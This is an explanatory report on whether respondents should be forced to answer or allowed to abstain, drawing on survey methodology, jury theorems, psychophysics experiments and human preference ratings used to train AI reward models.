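# Forced Answers and the Option to Abstain: Evidence from Surveys, Exams, Diagnosis, Forecasting and Human Feedback on AI

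## Two ways of asking for a judgment

Anyone who collects people's judgments, whether for an opinion poll, an exam, a medical study or the training of an AI system, has to decide whether respondents may decline to answer. Under forced choice, every respondent must pick one of the substantive answers. Permitting abstention lets them say "don't know" or leave the question blank instead. The decision affects the pooled result, which is the single figure, ranking or verdict computed from all the answers. Survey researchers, examiners, psychologists and forecasters have all studied this decision, and their advice differs.

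Suppose a company shows 100 people two chatbot answers to the same medical question and asks which one is more accurate. In one version, the screen has two buttons, A and B, and people must press one to continue. The company gets 56 votes for A and 44 for B. The other version adds a third button, "I can't tell". In that version, 31 people choose A, 19 choose B and 50 press the third button.

A wins either way, but the company ends up with different data. It cannot work out from the 56–44 split how many people had any grounds for their vote. Twelve people who know the answer and 88 who toss a coin would produce that split on average, and so would 100 people who each lean very slightly towards A. The three-button version separates the people who were willing to commit themselves from those who weren't. But it doesn't distinguish someone with no idea from someone with a fairly good hunch if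 both pressed "I can't tell".

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators with science or engineering degrees compared two anonymous AI responses, mainly on correctness. They chose from four labels: A is better, B is better, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". The instructions explicitly allowed a tie when the two answers were equivalent.

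### What counts as forcing

A task is strictly forced choice only if people cannot get past the question without answering it. Many designs that look forced do not meet this standard. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, leaves "don't know" off its self-administered attitude questions but lets people skip them, according to Elkjær and Wlezien's *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024). Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) notes that its international surveys have typically not offered the option explicitly. In web questionnaires, however, mandatory answers are a common default that methodologists advise against, according to *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers*, an experimental study of online surveys. An experiment that removes the "don't know" option but still lets people skip,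 as Elkjær and Wlezien's did, therefore probably understates the effect of making answers mandatory.

A rating scale can force a choice without appearing to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two scales that developers use to compare AI responses. The five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one response, at least slightly.

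"Forced choice" also has an unrelated meaning in personality testing, where it refers to a questionnaire format in which people choose between statements that sound about equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I get on with most people". The format is meant to stop test-takers from agreeing with everything that makes them look good.

### The forms abstention takes

The most familiar form of abstention is a "don't know" printed among the options, but respondents can also volunteer one. Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Using “Don’t Know” Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis* that interviewers are traditionally trained not to mention the option, to record it only if the respondent brings it up, and even then to follow with a probe such as "what is your best guess?" Respondents who are recorded as "don't know" have therefore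 given that answer despite some pressure, so a rate of 5 percent in such interviews is not comparable with 5 percent on a form that prints the option.

Skips and blanks carry less information. When a forecaster skips a tournament question or a student leaves an exam answer blank, the record shows only that the answer is missing, so running out of time looks the same as not knowing. In medicine, the equivalent is an inconclusive test result, which is neither positive nor negative. The abstention may then come from the instrument rather than from a person.

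Comparisons add another possible response, the tie, in which a rater reports that neither of two options is better. It belongs on the list because the rater has picked neither option, but it differs from the others because the rater may know everything about both. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) recorded ties separately from failures to compare. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and let them prefer one clip, call the clips equally good, or report that they could not compare them. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the pairs that people could not compare out of the database.

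When a form offers a middle category but no "don't know", some people choose the middle to abstain. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, randomly assigned 1,282 students at an Austrian university to answer 20 items on scales with or without a middle category and with or without a "don't know". Students who had only the middle category chose it about 7.1 times on average, compared with about 4.0 times when they also had a "don't know". Adding a middle category barely changed the number of "don't know" answers (6.4 against 6.1). So a good part of what looked like moderate opinion was abstention, while the people who answered "don't know" were mostly not moderates who lacked a middle category. A tie button without a "can't tell" option may well attract the same mixture of real ties and abstentions.

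### Why people abstain

The reasons behind an abstention are a separate matter from its form, and the form seldom reveals them. Six reasons recur across the fields.

- No knowledge. The question has a right answer and the person does not have it. In the survey by Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, cancer doctors who felt they knew too little to recommend medicinal cannabis gave a median of seven "don't know" answers, against two among those who felt they knew enough.
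- No opinion. The question asks for a view and the person has never formed one. Survey researchers call the answer such a person gives under pressure a non-attitude. One respondent wrote to Elkjær and Wlezien to complain of having to take a side on the federal estate tax, and asked them to consider the answer "forced and therefore invalid".
- Equal options. The person has weighed both sides and found nothing between them, or holds mixed feelings that the available answers do not fit.
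- An unclear question. The wording is obscure, the context is missing, or the person cannot tell what the points on the scale mean.
- Unwillingness. The person has an answer and prefers to keep it private. *‘Don’t Know’ Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police* (2017) lists the refusal to reveal a sensitive or controversial opinion among the meanings of "I don't know". These abstentions are the most likely to bias a result, since people who hide an unpopular view all remove answers from the same side.
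- Low effort. The person could work out an answer but takes the quickest way through, which researchers call satisficing.

These reasons call for different remedies, so a designer who uses a single button for several of them can't tell which remedy is needed. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports a small pilot in which ten people chose between two possible directions for future research, one that a paper's authors had recommended and one plausible alternative. They could abstain if the context was too thin, the options were unclear or they lacked the expertise. Of 108 responses, 13 were abstentions, but that count doesn't show whether the designer should write better prompts to fix thin context or recruit other people to fix a lack of expertise. The label "both bad / cannot judge" in the audit of AI responses has a worse version of this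 problem, because it combines a confident verdict that both answers are wrong with the absence of a verdict.

Abstentions are still worth counting even when people don't explain them. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) covers 161 questions from 11 surveys. Across questions, the share of people who said "don't know" accounted for about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who answered. A high abstention rate therefore tends to mean that the people who did answer were also less sure.

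### The two worries

The case against forcing an answer is that it mixes guesses with real judgments. Nothing in the data marks which are which, so they all count equally in the pooled result. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of training AI systems on human ratings, much of which, they write, "models noise as signal and elicitation artifacts as human values". The guesses may also be biased. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers and for certain kinds of formatting among the known biases in AI comparison data, and a rater who has no idea which of two answers is more accurate may well choose on such grounds. Collecting more of these guesses does not help, because they favor the same side instead of balancing out as random guesses would.

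The case against abstention is that it discards weak but real knowledge. A person who is right 60 percent of the time may feel unsure and abstain. Yet if 101 such people each gave a best guess, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Surveys have tended to omit "don't know", a habit Elkjær and Wlezien trace largely to work by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest.

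Both worries can be justified, and they are about different people. Some respondents have no judgment to report but answer anyway, while others have one and withhold it. The size of each group has to be measured, and it varies with the topic, the population and what people stand to lose by guessing.

### Finding an answer and describing a population

How much either worry matters also depends on what the pooled result is for. The question "Which of these two answers is more accurate?" has a correct reply whatever the raters think, and researchers ask many people in order to find it. In a truth-seeking task like this, a "don't know" is a missing measurement, and a forced guess is useful to the extent that the guesser does better than chance.

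The only correct answer to "Which of these two answers do you prefer?" is what people actually prefer. When the task is to describe opinions, as it is here, an accurate description includes the people who have no view. If 40 percent of a country has no opinion on the estate tax, a poll that reports only support and opposition misrepresents public opinion, however carefully the pollster drew the sample.

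The wording of a question does not always determine which task people think they are doing. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators believe, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one specified standard. Such a standard gives each item a right label, even though it isn't a fact about the world. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feeling, and 0.78 in the group asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and given detailed guidelines. A third group was asked the criteria question with only a short definition,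 and their agreement was 0.15, no better than in the group asked for their feelings. Without a standard they could apply, these annotators seem to have relied on their own views, although the question asked about criteria.

Both kinds of task occur in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method for which much of the human rating of AI outputs is done. In Lambert's account, it begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and people indicate which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model adapted to give each response a single score, until its scores predict the raters' choices. In the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal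 scores therefore predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that 73 percent will choose it. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. People judge only a small fraction of what the system produces, and the reward model extends their judgments to the rest. If some of those judgments are guesses, the reward model is trained to predict the guesses too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater responds at random. Gradations of preference tend to be lost before training. Lambert notes that even developers who collected ratings on the eight-point scale reduced them to "A" or "B" first.

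Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what role raters' judgments are meant to play. The judgments may be evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. They may also stand in for the developers' own preferences, or carry some authority of their own because the raters represent the public. For facts, Coyne would choose raters for their expertise and accept a majority verdict. For community beliefs, Coyne would use a representative pool and preserve the percentage holding each view in training, because the spread of views is what is being measured. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of the second kind, in which 3,603 people in five countries were told to rely solely on their own opinion when ranking responses.

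When experts who cannot judge an item drop out, the remaining pool is if anything better suited to finding the answer, but a representative pool stops being representative when people without an opinion drop out. Many instructions do not specify which kind of pool raters are in. In Coyne's example, labelers for OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that sentence of the instructions did not specify whose standard of harm to apply. A rater who hesitates over such a task may lack facts or may not know whose judgment to give, and a "cannot judge" button would record both in the same way.

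## How guesses and blanks change a pooled answer

Suppose 100 people vote on a yes/no question that has a correct answer. The majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties. Three invented crowds show how much the case for abstention depends on what the voters know.

In the first crowd, ten people know the answer and ninety guess at random. If only the ten vote, the result is always right. If everyone has to vote, the majority is wrong whenever more than 50 of the guessers choose the wrong answer, and it is right only about 85 percent of the time.

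The second crowd also has ten people who know the answer, but the question misleads the other ninety, who each have only a 40 percent chance of guessing right. When everyone must answer, the majority is right about 20 percent of the time, while the ten answering alone would still always be right.

Nobody in the third crowd is sure, but each person has a 55 percent chance of being right. When they are all forced to vote, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If everyone who feels unsure abstains, there is no result.

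| Crowd | Average accuracy | Forced majority is right, 100 people | Forced majority is right, 1,000 people in the same mix | Only people who are sure vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent know, the rest guess at random | 55% | 85% | over 99.9% | always right |
| Ten percent know, the rest are right 40% of the time | 46% | 20% | 0.3% | always right |
| Everyone is right 55% of the time | 55% | 84% | over 99.9% | no votes |

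When everyone must vote, the first and third crowds both split about 55–45 on average, so their votes can't be used to tell them apart. Adding a "don't know" button would make one crowd's result perfect and leave the other with no result.

Adding more people makes the majority more accurate in the first and third crowds and less accurate in the second. This follows from the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) restates it. If independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows, and if they are each more likely to be wrong, it falls towards zero. Later versions let accuracy vary from person to person and require only that the average exceed one half, according to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*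 (Karge, 2026). When ten percent of a crowd know the answer, the average falls below one half if the others are right less than about 44 percent of the time.

The size of the lead also matters, and the same lead can be stronger evidence when voters were free to abstain. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for independent voters who are all right with probability p. A majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where q is 1 − p. For a given p, this depends only on the lead, not on the total number of voters. In the chatbot example at the start of this report, answer A led by 12 votes on both screens, 56–44 with two buttons and 31–19 with three. If the forced voters are right 55 percent of the time, a 12-vote lead is correct with probability 92 percent. If those who chose to vote are right 62 percent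 of the time, the probability is 99.7 percent.

### How much each vote should count

An organizer who knew everyone's accuracy could do better by weighting the votes than by either forcing the weaker voters to answer or excusing them. Shapley and Grofman show that the best rule gives each vote a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that person's chance of being right.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone votes, the odds on "yes" are even. A "yes" from someone who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a "no" divides them by 9. Each further independent vote multiplies or divides the odds again. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the organizer can add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

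With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.20 at 0.55, 0.41 at 0.6 and 2.20 at 0.9. One person who is right 90 percent of the time counts as much as about eleven who are right 55 percent of the time. The weight grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the ten who know should decide the first crowd's answer. The weight is negative when p is below 0.5. Each misled guesser in the second crowd has a weight of −0.41, so the ideal organizer would count those votes for the opposite side.

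A ballot with an abstain option is a rough version of this scheme, since it lets people report their confidence on a scale with only two levels, zero and one. Someone at p = 0.5 loses nothing by abstaining, but someone at p = 0.55 has a little to contribute and must either cast a vote that counts as much as an expert's or abstain.

Shapley and Grofman's five-person example shows how much accuracy is lost when the levels are missing. Two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7 percent of the time, less than the 90 percent from asking one expert alone. The best weighting lets the two experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7 percent. If the three weaker members all abstain, the experts have to toss a coin when they disagree, and accuracy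 is 90 percent. If just one of the three votes, it is 91.8 percent. So whether a weak voter should abstain depends partly on what the other weak voters do.

The weights may matter less in very large groups. *One person, one weight* simulated large groups whose members varied in skill, and the best weighting almost always picked the same answer as a simple majority. This supports counting votes equally, but the simulations used a jury-theorem setting, which assumes that people err independently.

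The weights also depend on independence, and on the milder assumptions that the organizer knows each p and that the two answers are equally likely at the outset. If they aren't equally likely, the less likely one should need more than half of the total weight to win. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because people who don't know an answer often rely on the same cue.

Suppose the ninety guessers in the first crowd all pick the longer answer, which is correct half the time. Each guesser is still right 50 percent of the time, but they now vote as a block, so the forced majority is right 50 percent of the time instead of 85. If everyone in the third crowd relies on the same cue, and that cue is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is also right 55 percent of the time, however many people vote. When votes are dependent, agreement can even be a sign of error. In one of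 Shapley and Grofman's examples, exactly one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, so a unanimous verdict must be false.

Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the weighting result from votes to other inputs, including degrees of belief. An organizer could therefore ask people how sure they are instead of making them vote or abstain, provided that their stated confidence tracks their accuracy.

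Karge's own theorem concerns voters who have to learn their accuracy. They answer a series of practice questions with feedback after each one, and vote on the final question only if they are sufficiently confident that they do better than a coin toss. A person who is right with probability p adds (2p − 1) times their probability of voting to the expected lead of the correct answer. This contribution is negative when p is below one half, so the group gains when such people learn to abstain. Under the theorem's conditions, which include independent errors and average accuracy above one half, the probability that the majority is right again approaches one as the group grows. The result depends heavily on the practice questions, because people who have never had feedback have no record from which to judge their accuracy.

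### Why an uninformed voter may prefer to abstain

So far the organizer has decided who should vote, but a voter who wants the group to be right may choose to abstain without being told to, as *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows. The paper starts with the 1994 Illinois election, in which about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that appeared earlier on the same ballot. The time and effort of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there.

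In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, and everyone wants the better one to win. At least one voter knows which is better. The uninformed voters think there is a 90 percent chance that the status quo is better.

Uninformed voters can go wrong by voting for the status quo, even though it looks like the obvious choice, because a vote matters only if it changes the result. If they all back the status quo, one of their votes can be decisive only when other people have voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only when the alternative is better, so a decisive vote for the status quo is a mistake. Switching to the alternative doesn't solve the problem, because if all the uninformed voters switched, each would want to switch back.

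If the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can change the outcome only by cancelling the correct vote of a single informed voter and creating a tie. The uninformed voter therefore does better to abstain, even though voting is free and one option looks far more promising.

The argument applies only when people want the same thing and the less informed can defer to someone who knows more. In the third crowd, nobody knows more than anybody else, so there is no reason to abstain.

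Most groups fall between those extremes. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models electorates in which everyone knows something and accuracy varies continuously. People vote if their accuracy exceeds a threshold and abstain otherwise. If accuracy is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the threshold in a large electorate is about 71 percent, and 59 percent of people vote. In another of McMurray's examples, more than half still vote even though the best-informed people are right only 51 percent of the time.

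McMurray's threshold formula implies that, in a large electorate, a person should vote if his or her optimal (log-odds) weight is at least half the weight for the average accuracy of those who vote. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time should therefore vote only if those who vote are right less than about 60 percent of the time on average.

In this model, the threshold that people choose for themselves is also the best one for the group. Requiring everyone to vote makes the result less accurate, and so does discouraging moderately informed people who would have voted. A person's decision to vote is some evidence of how good their information is, and forcing everyone to vote removes that evidence.

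*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested whether real people behave this way. The researchers put Princeton students into groups of seven and paid them when the majority identified the correct one of two jars. Each student had a one-in-four chance of learning the answer. When the jars were equally likely to be correct, uninformed students abstained 91 percent of the time. When one jar had a 5/9 chance of being correct, they abstained 73 percent of the time, although the theory predicted that they would all still abstain. In other rounds, a computer cast four votes for the first jar whichever jar was correct. When the jars were equally likely in those rounds, uninformed students voted for the second jar 77 percent of the time, which offset the computer's votes and left the decision to the informed students.

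Schlangenotto, Schnedler and Vadovic (2020), in *Against All Odds*, got a very different result in a lecture hall. They divided a first-year class into groups of 36 and used an urn of blue and green balls, 50 of one color and 49 of the other. One student in each group, the expert, learned which color was more common. Each of the others saw a single ball, which is almost worthless as evidence. If everyone but the expert had abstained, the group's chance of being right would have been more than 30 percentage points higher than if everyone had voted. Only 6 percent abstained, rising to 13 percent after students talked with their neighbors for five minutes. Given how many others voted, each student did best to vote too. But when asked how they would program a whole group of robots, more than half still had every robot vote.

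People can also defer too much. In Morton and Tyran's *Let the experts decide?* (2011), many of the less informed committee members abstained even when the gap in information was modest and the group would have done best if everyone had voted. An abstain button lets respondents decide how sure they need to be before answering, and these experiments give little reason to expect that they will set that threshold well without guidance.

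### Blanks in an estimate of a population

A pooled answer meant to measure a population can be wrong because the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. For this purpose, accuracy is no longer the reason to prefer one person's answer to another's.

Suppose researchers ask a random sample of a town's residents a yes/no question. Seventy percent answer, and 60 percent of those say yes, so 42 percent of the sample said yes (0.7 × 0.6). The true share is 42 percent if none of the other 30 percent would have said yes, and 72 percent if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the missing answers.

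*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives the general rule that the width of the range equals the share of people who did not answer, and a larger sample does not shrink it. If the town survey had approached 1,000 people, the usual margin of error on the 60 percent figure would be about 3.6 points either way. Approaching 100,000 would reduce that margin to about 0.4 points, but the range would still be 30 points wide.

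If they had to report one number without knowing anything about the silent group, Dominitz and Manski would choose the midpoint, 57 percent, because it can be wrong by at most 15 points, while the usual figure of 60 percent could be wrong by as much as 18. The survey would also show 57 percent on average if the silent 30 percent were forced to answer and all tossed coins, because random guesses pull a percentage towards 50.

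Pollsters usually drop blanks when they calculate a candidate's support. In a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 that Dominitz and Manski use as an illustration, 49 percent of respondents chose Donald Trump, 41 percent chose Joe Biden, and 10 percent said "don't know" or refused to answer. Dropping that 10 percent means dividing 49 by 90, which gives Trump 54.4 percent. His support among all respondents could be anywhere from 49 percent, if none of the 10 percent favored him, to 59 percent, if all of them did.

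The same example shows why many researchers find these bounds unhelpful. The callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part. A range that allowed for everyone who didn't take part would run from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. The statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds on survey data in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

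Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that a precise figure is no more informative than the bounds if it rests on an assumption nobody can defend. The bounds are best treated as a starting point, since they show how much of a published percentage comes from data and how much from assumptions. A researcher who can defend a claim about the silent group can then narrow the bounds. If between 40 and 80 percent of the town's silent residents would say yes, the overall share lies between 54 and 66 percent, which is enough to establish a majority.

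The bounds also assume that all the silent residents have a yes-or-no opinion. If they have no opinion, the result is 42 percent yes, 28 percent no and 30 percent neither.

### When dropping the blanks is harmless

Dropping the blanks gives the right percentage if the people who left them would have answered like everyone else. If a page fails to load for a random 30 percent of respondents, the result is less precise but not biased. Statisticians call such answers missing completely at random.

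A second kind of missing answer can be corrected for. Suppose half the town is young and half is old. Only 25 of 50 young people answer, 20 of them saying yes, while 45 of 50 old people answer, 22 of them saying yes. The raw figure is again 42 out of 70, or 60 percent. If the people who answered are typical of their age group, weighting the two groups equally raises the estimate to 64 percent. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing term because the blanks are random only within each age group.

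Selective missingness is harder to deal with because whether people leave a blank depends on the answer they would have given. Suppose 70 percent of the town would truthfully say yes, but yes is the embarrassing answer. If 60 percent of the yes side and 93 percent of the no side are willing to reply, the survey records 42 percent yes, 28 percent no and 30 percent blank. It would record the same figures in a town split 60–40 where 70 percent of each side replied. Dropping the blanks gives 60 percent yes in both towns, which is correct for the second but 10 points too low for the first. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) point out in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that researchers cannot tell from the data alone why values are missing.

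Recording why answers are missing can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this with a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's status was missing because they had moved away during the survey, plausibly for reasons unrelated to HIV. Treating only those cases as missing at random narrowed the bounds without any assumption about the rest. In the town survey, if 20 of every 30 blanks came from a page that failed to load, the researcher could set those aside. With ten blanks left, the true share would be between 52.5 and 65 percent (42 to 52 out of 80), instead of between 42 and 72 percent.

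Selective blanks can also lead a group to the wrong answer on a factual question. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) notes that Condorcet's theorem assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote is unrelated to which option a person favors. Suppose 100 reviewers have to judge whether a document contains a mistake. Reviewers who think they have found one will confidently say yes, while those who have found nothing may feel unable to rule one out and press "can't tell". If the document is clean, but ten reviewers misread it and the other ninety press "can't tell", the vote is 10–0 that it contains a mistake. If the organizer had forced the other ninety to answer, most would probably have said no, and the majority would have been right.

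## Whether people know more than they say when they decline to answer

In the example of the clean document, forcing reviewers to answer would have corrected the result because those who pressed "can't tell" still had some useful information. Researchers can test whether this is true of real people by making them guess anyway and comparing the guesses with chance. An early experiment of this kind, on the sense of pressure, found that people knew a good deal even when they said they didn't know. Survey researchers who pressed people for answers to political questions found almost no such hidden knowledge.

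### Guesses about small differences in weight

In the 1880s the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested whether there is a smallest difference that people can perceive. Many psychologists believed that people could not tell two sensations apart if they were too close in strength, which would mean that someone forced to choose between them would be wrong as often as right. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow proposed instead that accuracy falls gradually towards one half as the difference shrinks, but stays above chance as long as any difference remains.

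Peirce and Jastrow used themselves as subjects. The subject rested a fingertip against the beam of a converted post-office scale, through which a one-kilogram weight pressed on the finger with a quarter of its force. Out of the subject's sight, the operator either added a small weight and then took it off, or took it off and then put it back. The subject had to say which had happened and could not answer "equal". A shuffled pack of cards determined the order each time, so that the subject could not outguess the operator. After each judgment, the subject also rated their confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

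| Confidence mark | Peirce, differences of 15–60 g | Jastrow, 15–60 g | Jastrow, 5–20 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% right (706 judgments) | 70% right (1,123) | 67% right (1,560) |
| 1 | 82% right (282) | 84% right (594) | 86% right (115) |
| 2 | 90% right (102) | 94% right (196) | none |
| 3 | 97% right (35) | 97% right (62) | none |

With the smallest weights, Jastrow had no confidence in 1,560 of 1,675 judgments, yet he got 1,038 of those right, compared with about 780 expected from random guessing. If he had pressed an "I can't tell" button whenever his confidence was zero, the experiment would have lost 93 percent of the data from those sessions.

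The evidence comes from two practiced observers who were testing a theory. Jastrow also had an unconscious habit of tracking how often each order had come up and answering accordingly. This could have helped him a little, because each pack held 12 cards of one color and 13 of the other. The paper reports no such habit for Peirce, so his 62 percent is probably more reliable.

The confidence marks were informative too. For a given difference in weight, the average mark was roughly proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of being right. Shapley and Grofman later showed that this quantity is the best weight for a vote. But the bottom of the scale was set too low, because a mark of zero would have given no weight to an independent judgment that is right 62 percent of the time. Such a judgment should get a weight of about 0.48, more than twice that of a voter who is right 55 percent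 of the time.

### The private threshold for speaking

Signal detection theory explains how people can often be right about things they feel unable to judge. It separates the evidence a person has from the amount of evidence they require before answering. In a hearing test, for example, one patient may press the button whenever they suspect a tone, while another who hears equally well presses it only when certain. The first will catch more tones but will also press more often during silence. The number of tones a patient catches therefore depends on both their hearing and their caution.

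Suppose the patient now hears two intervals, one of which contains a tone, and has to say which. Each interval leaves an impression whose strength varies randomly from trial to trial. In the simplest version of the theory, these strengths follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the tone makes the impression stronger by d′ (pronounced "d-prime") on average. The difference in strength has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so a patient who picks the stronger impression is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The formula contains no threshold because the patient only has to compare the two impressions and no longer has to decide whether one is strong enough to report.

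Adding a "can't tell" button reintroduces the threshold. Suppose two raters have identical evidence, with a d′ of about 0.71. Each rater presses the button when their impressions of the two options differ by too little, but the cautious rater sets the limit at one standard deviation of that difference and the bold rater sets it at a quarter of one.

| | Bold rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
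| Answers correctly | 60% | 31% |
| Answers wrongly | 23% | 7% |
| Presses "can't tell" | 17% | 62% |
| Accuracy if forced to guess on those "can't tell" items | 53% | 61% |
| Accuracy if forced on every item | 69% | 69% |

The bold rater gives about twice as many correct answers, but the cautious rater is right more often when answering, 82 percent of the time against 73. Only the last row shows that they are equally able. The cautious rater's figures are also close to those of Peirce, who gave a zero mark to 63 percent of judgments, got 62 percent of those right, and was right about 70 percent of the time overall.

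As the second-to-last row shows, how much information a forced guess contains depends on both the evidence and the person's threshold for answering. The bold rater abstains only when there is almost nothing to report, so forcing an answer on those items would add little.

Thresholds can move for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. When Jastrow went from weight differences of 15–60 grams to 5–20 grams, the share of zero marks for confidence rose from 57 to 93 percent, while overall accuracy fell only from 77 to 68 percent. Peirce and Jastrow attributed the loss of confidence to Jastrow no longer having the sensation of the 60-gram difference fresh in memory.

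A person forced to choose may still favor the first interval or the left-hand button. Randomizing the order, as the cards did, keeps this preference from systematically helping one answer, but the preference still lowers accuracy somewhat.

### The dispute over political knowledge

Political scientists measure what citizens know with short quizzes, which might ask what office a named politician holds. The usual score is the number of correct answers, so a "don't know" counts the same as a mistake. Mondak (2000), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, questioned whether such scores are valid. Mondak argued, there and in further work with Belinda Creel Davis and others, that some people who say "don't know" have partial knowledge, perhaps enough to rule out one or two of the options, and that whether they use it depends on personality, since confident or competitive people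 guess where others decline. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions that do not offer "don't know", as is good practice in educational testing. Miller and Orr, in *Experimenting with a ‘Third Way’ in Political Knowledge Estimation*, went further and argued for designs that eliminate the option altogether.

Mondak and Davis found that people generally score higher when "don't know" is discouraged (as cited in Lizotte and Sidman, 2009, *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*). But higher scores are weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because lucky guesses would raise them too. If 20 percent of respondents say "don't know" to a question with four options, and all of them must instead guess blindly, the share of correct answers rises by five percentage points on average.

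Personality can affect scores even if people who decline to answer have no hidden knowledge. Two people might each know the answers to six of ten questions with four options each. If one guesses blindly on the other four questions, that person scores seven on average, while the other says "don't know" and scores six. If both have to guess, both average seven. Forcing them to answer makes the comparison fair, but their scores then, on average, overstate what they know and depend partly on luck.

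Gender is the best-studied case. Men usually score higher than women on these quizzes, even when researchers adjust for education, income and interest in politics. Lizotte and Sidman pooled 11 surveys and found that 14.8 percent of men's responses and 23 percent of women's were "don't know". They attributed the difference to risk aversion, which would make women less willing to guess when unsure. To correct for guessing, they used a three-parameter item response model. In its standard form, the probability of a correct answer is g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the person's knowledge, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates people who know more from people who know less, and g is the chance that someone with no knowledge answers correctly. They had predicted that men would no longer score significantly higher after the correction. It shrank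 the gender gap by about 36 percent, so guessing seems to explain a substantial part of the gap but not most of it.

A similar problem affects quizzes for professionals. McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, gave two tests of autism knowledge to 396 school psychologists, audiologists and speech-language pathologists. They defined a person's guessing rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were wrong, "don't know" or missing. On both tests, this rate predicted scores better than any measure of training or experience did. But the formula counts every wrong answer as a guess, and some were probably sincere mistakes. On one of the tests, people with more years of practice and more clinical experience with autism had higher guessing rates. They may have been more willing to guess, or had more partial knowledge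 to guess with.

McMahon and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't force anyone to answer. They replaced every "don't know" and every skipped question with a random answer, which raised the average score on a 25-question test with four options per question from 54 to 60 percent. This gives cautious people the same chance of a lucky guess as everyone else, but it is fair to them only if their own guesses would have been no better than random.

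### Pressing people who said "don't know"

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007) let respondents choose "don't know" and then asked those who had done so for a best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. This method tests for hidden knowledge more directly than comparing total scores does, because it isolates the answers that people would give only if they had to.

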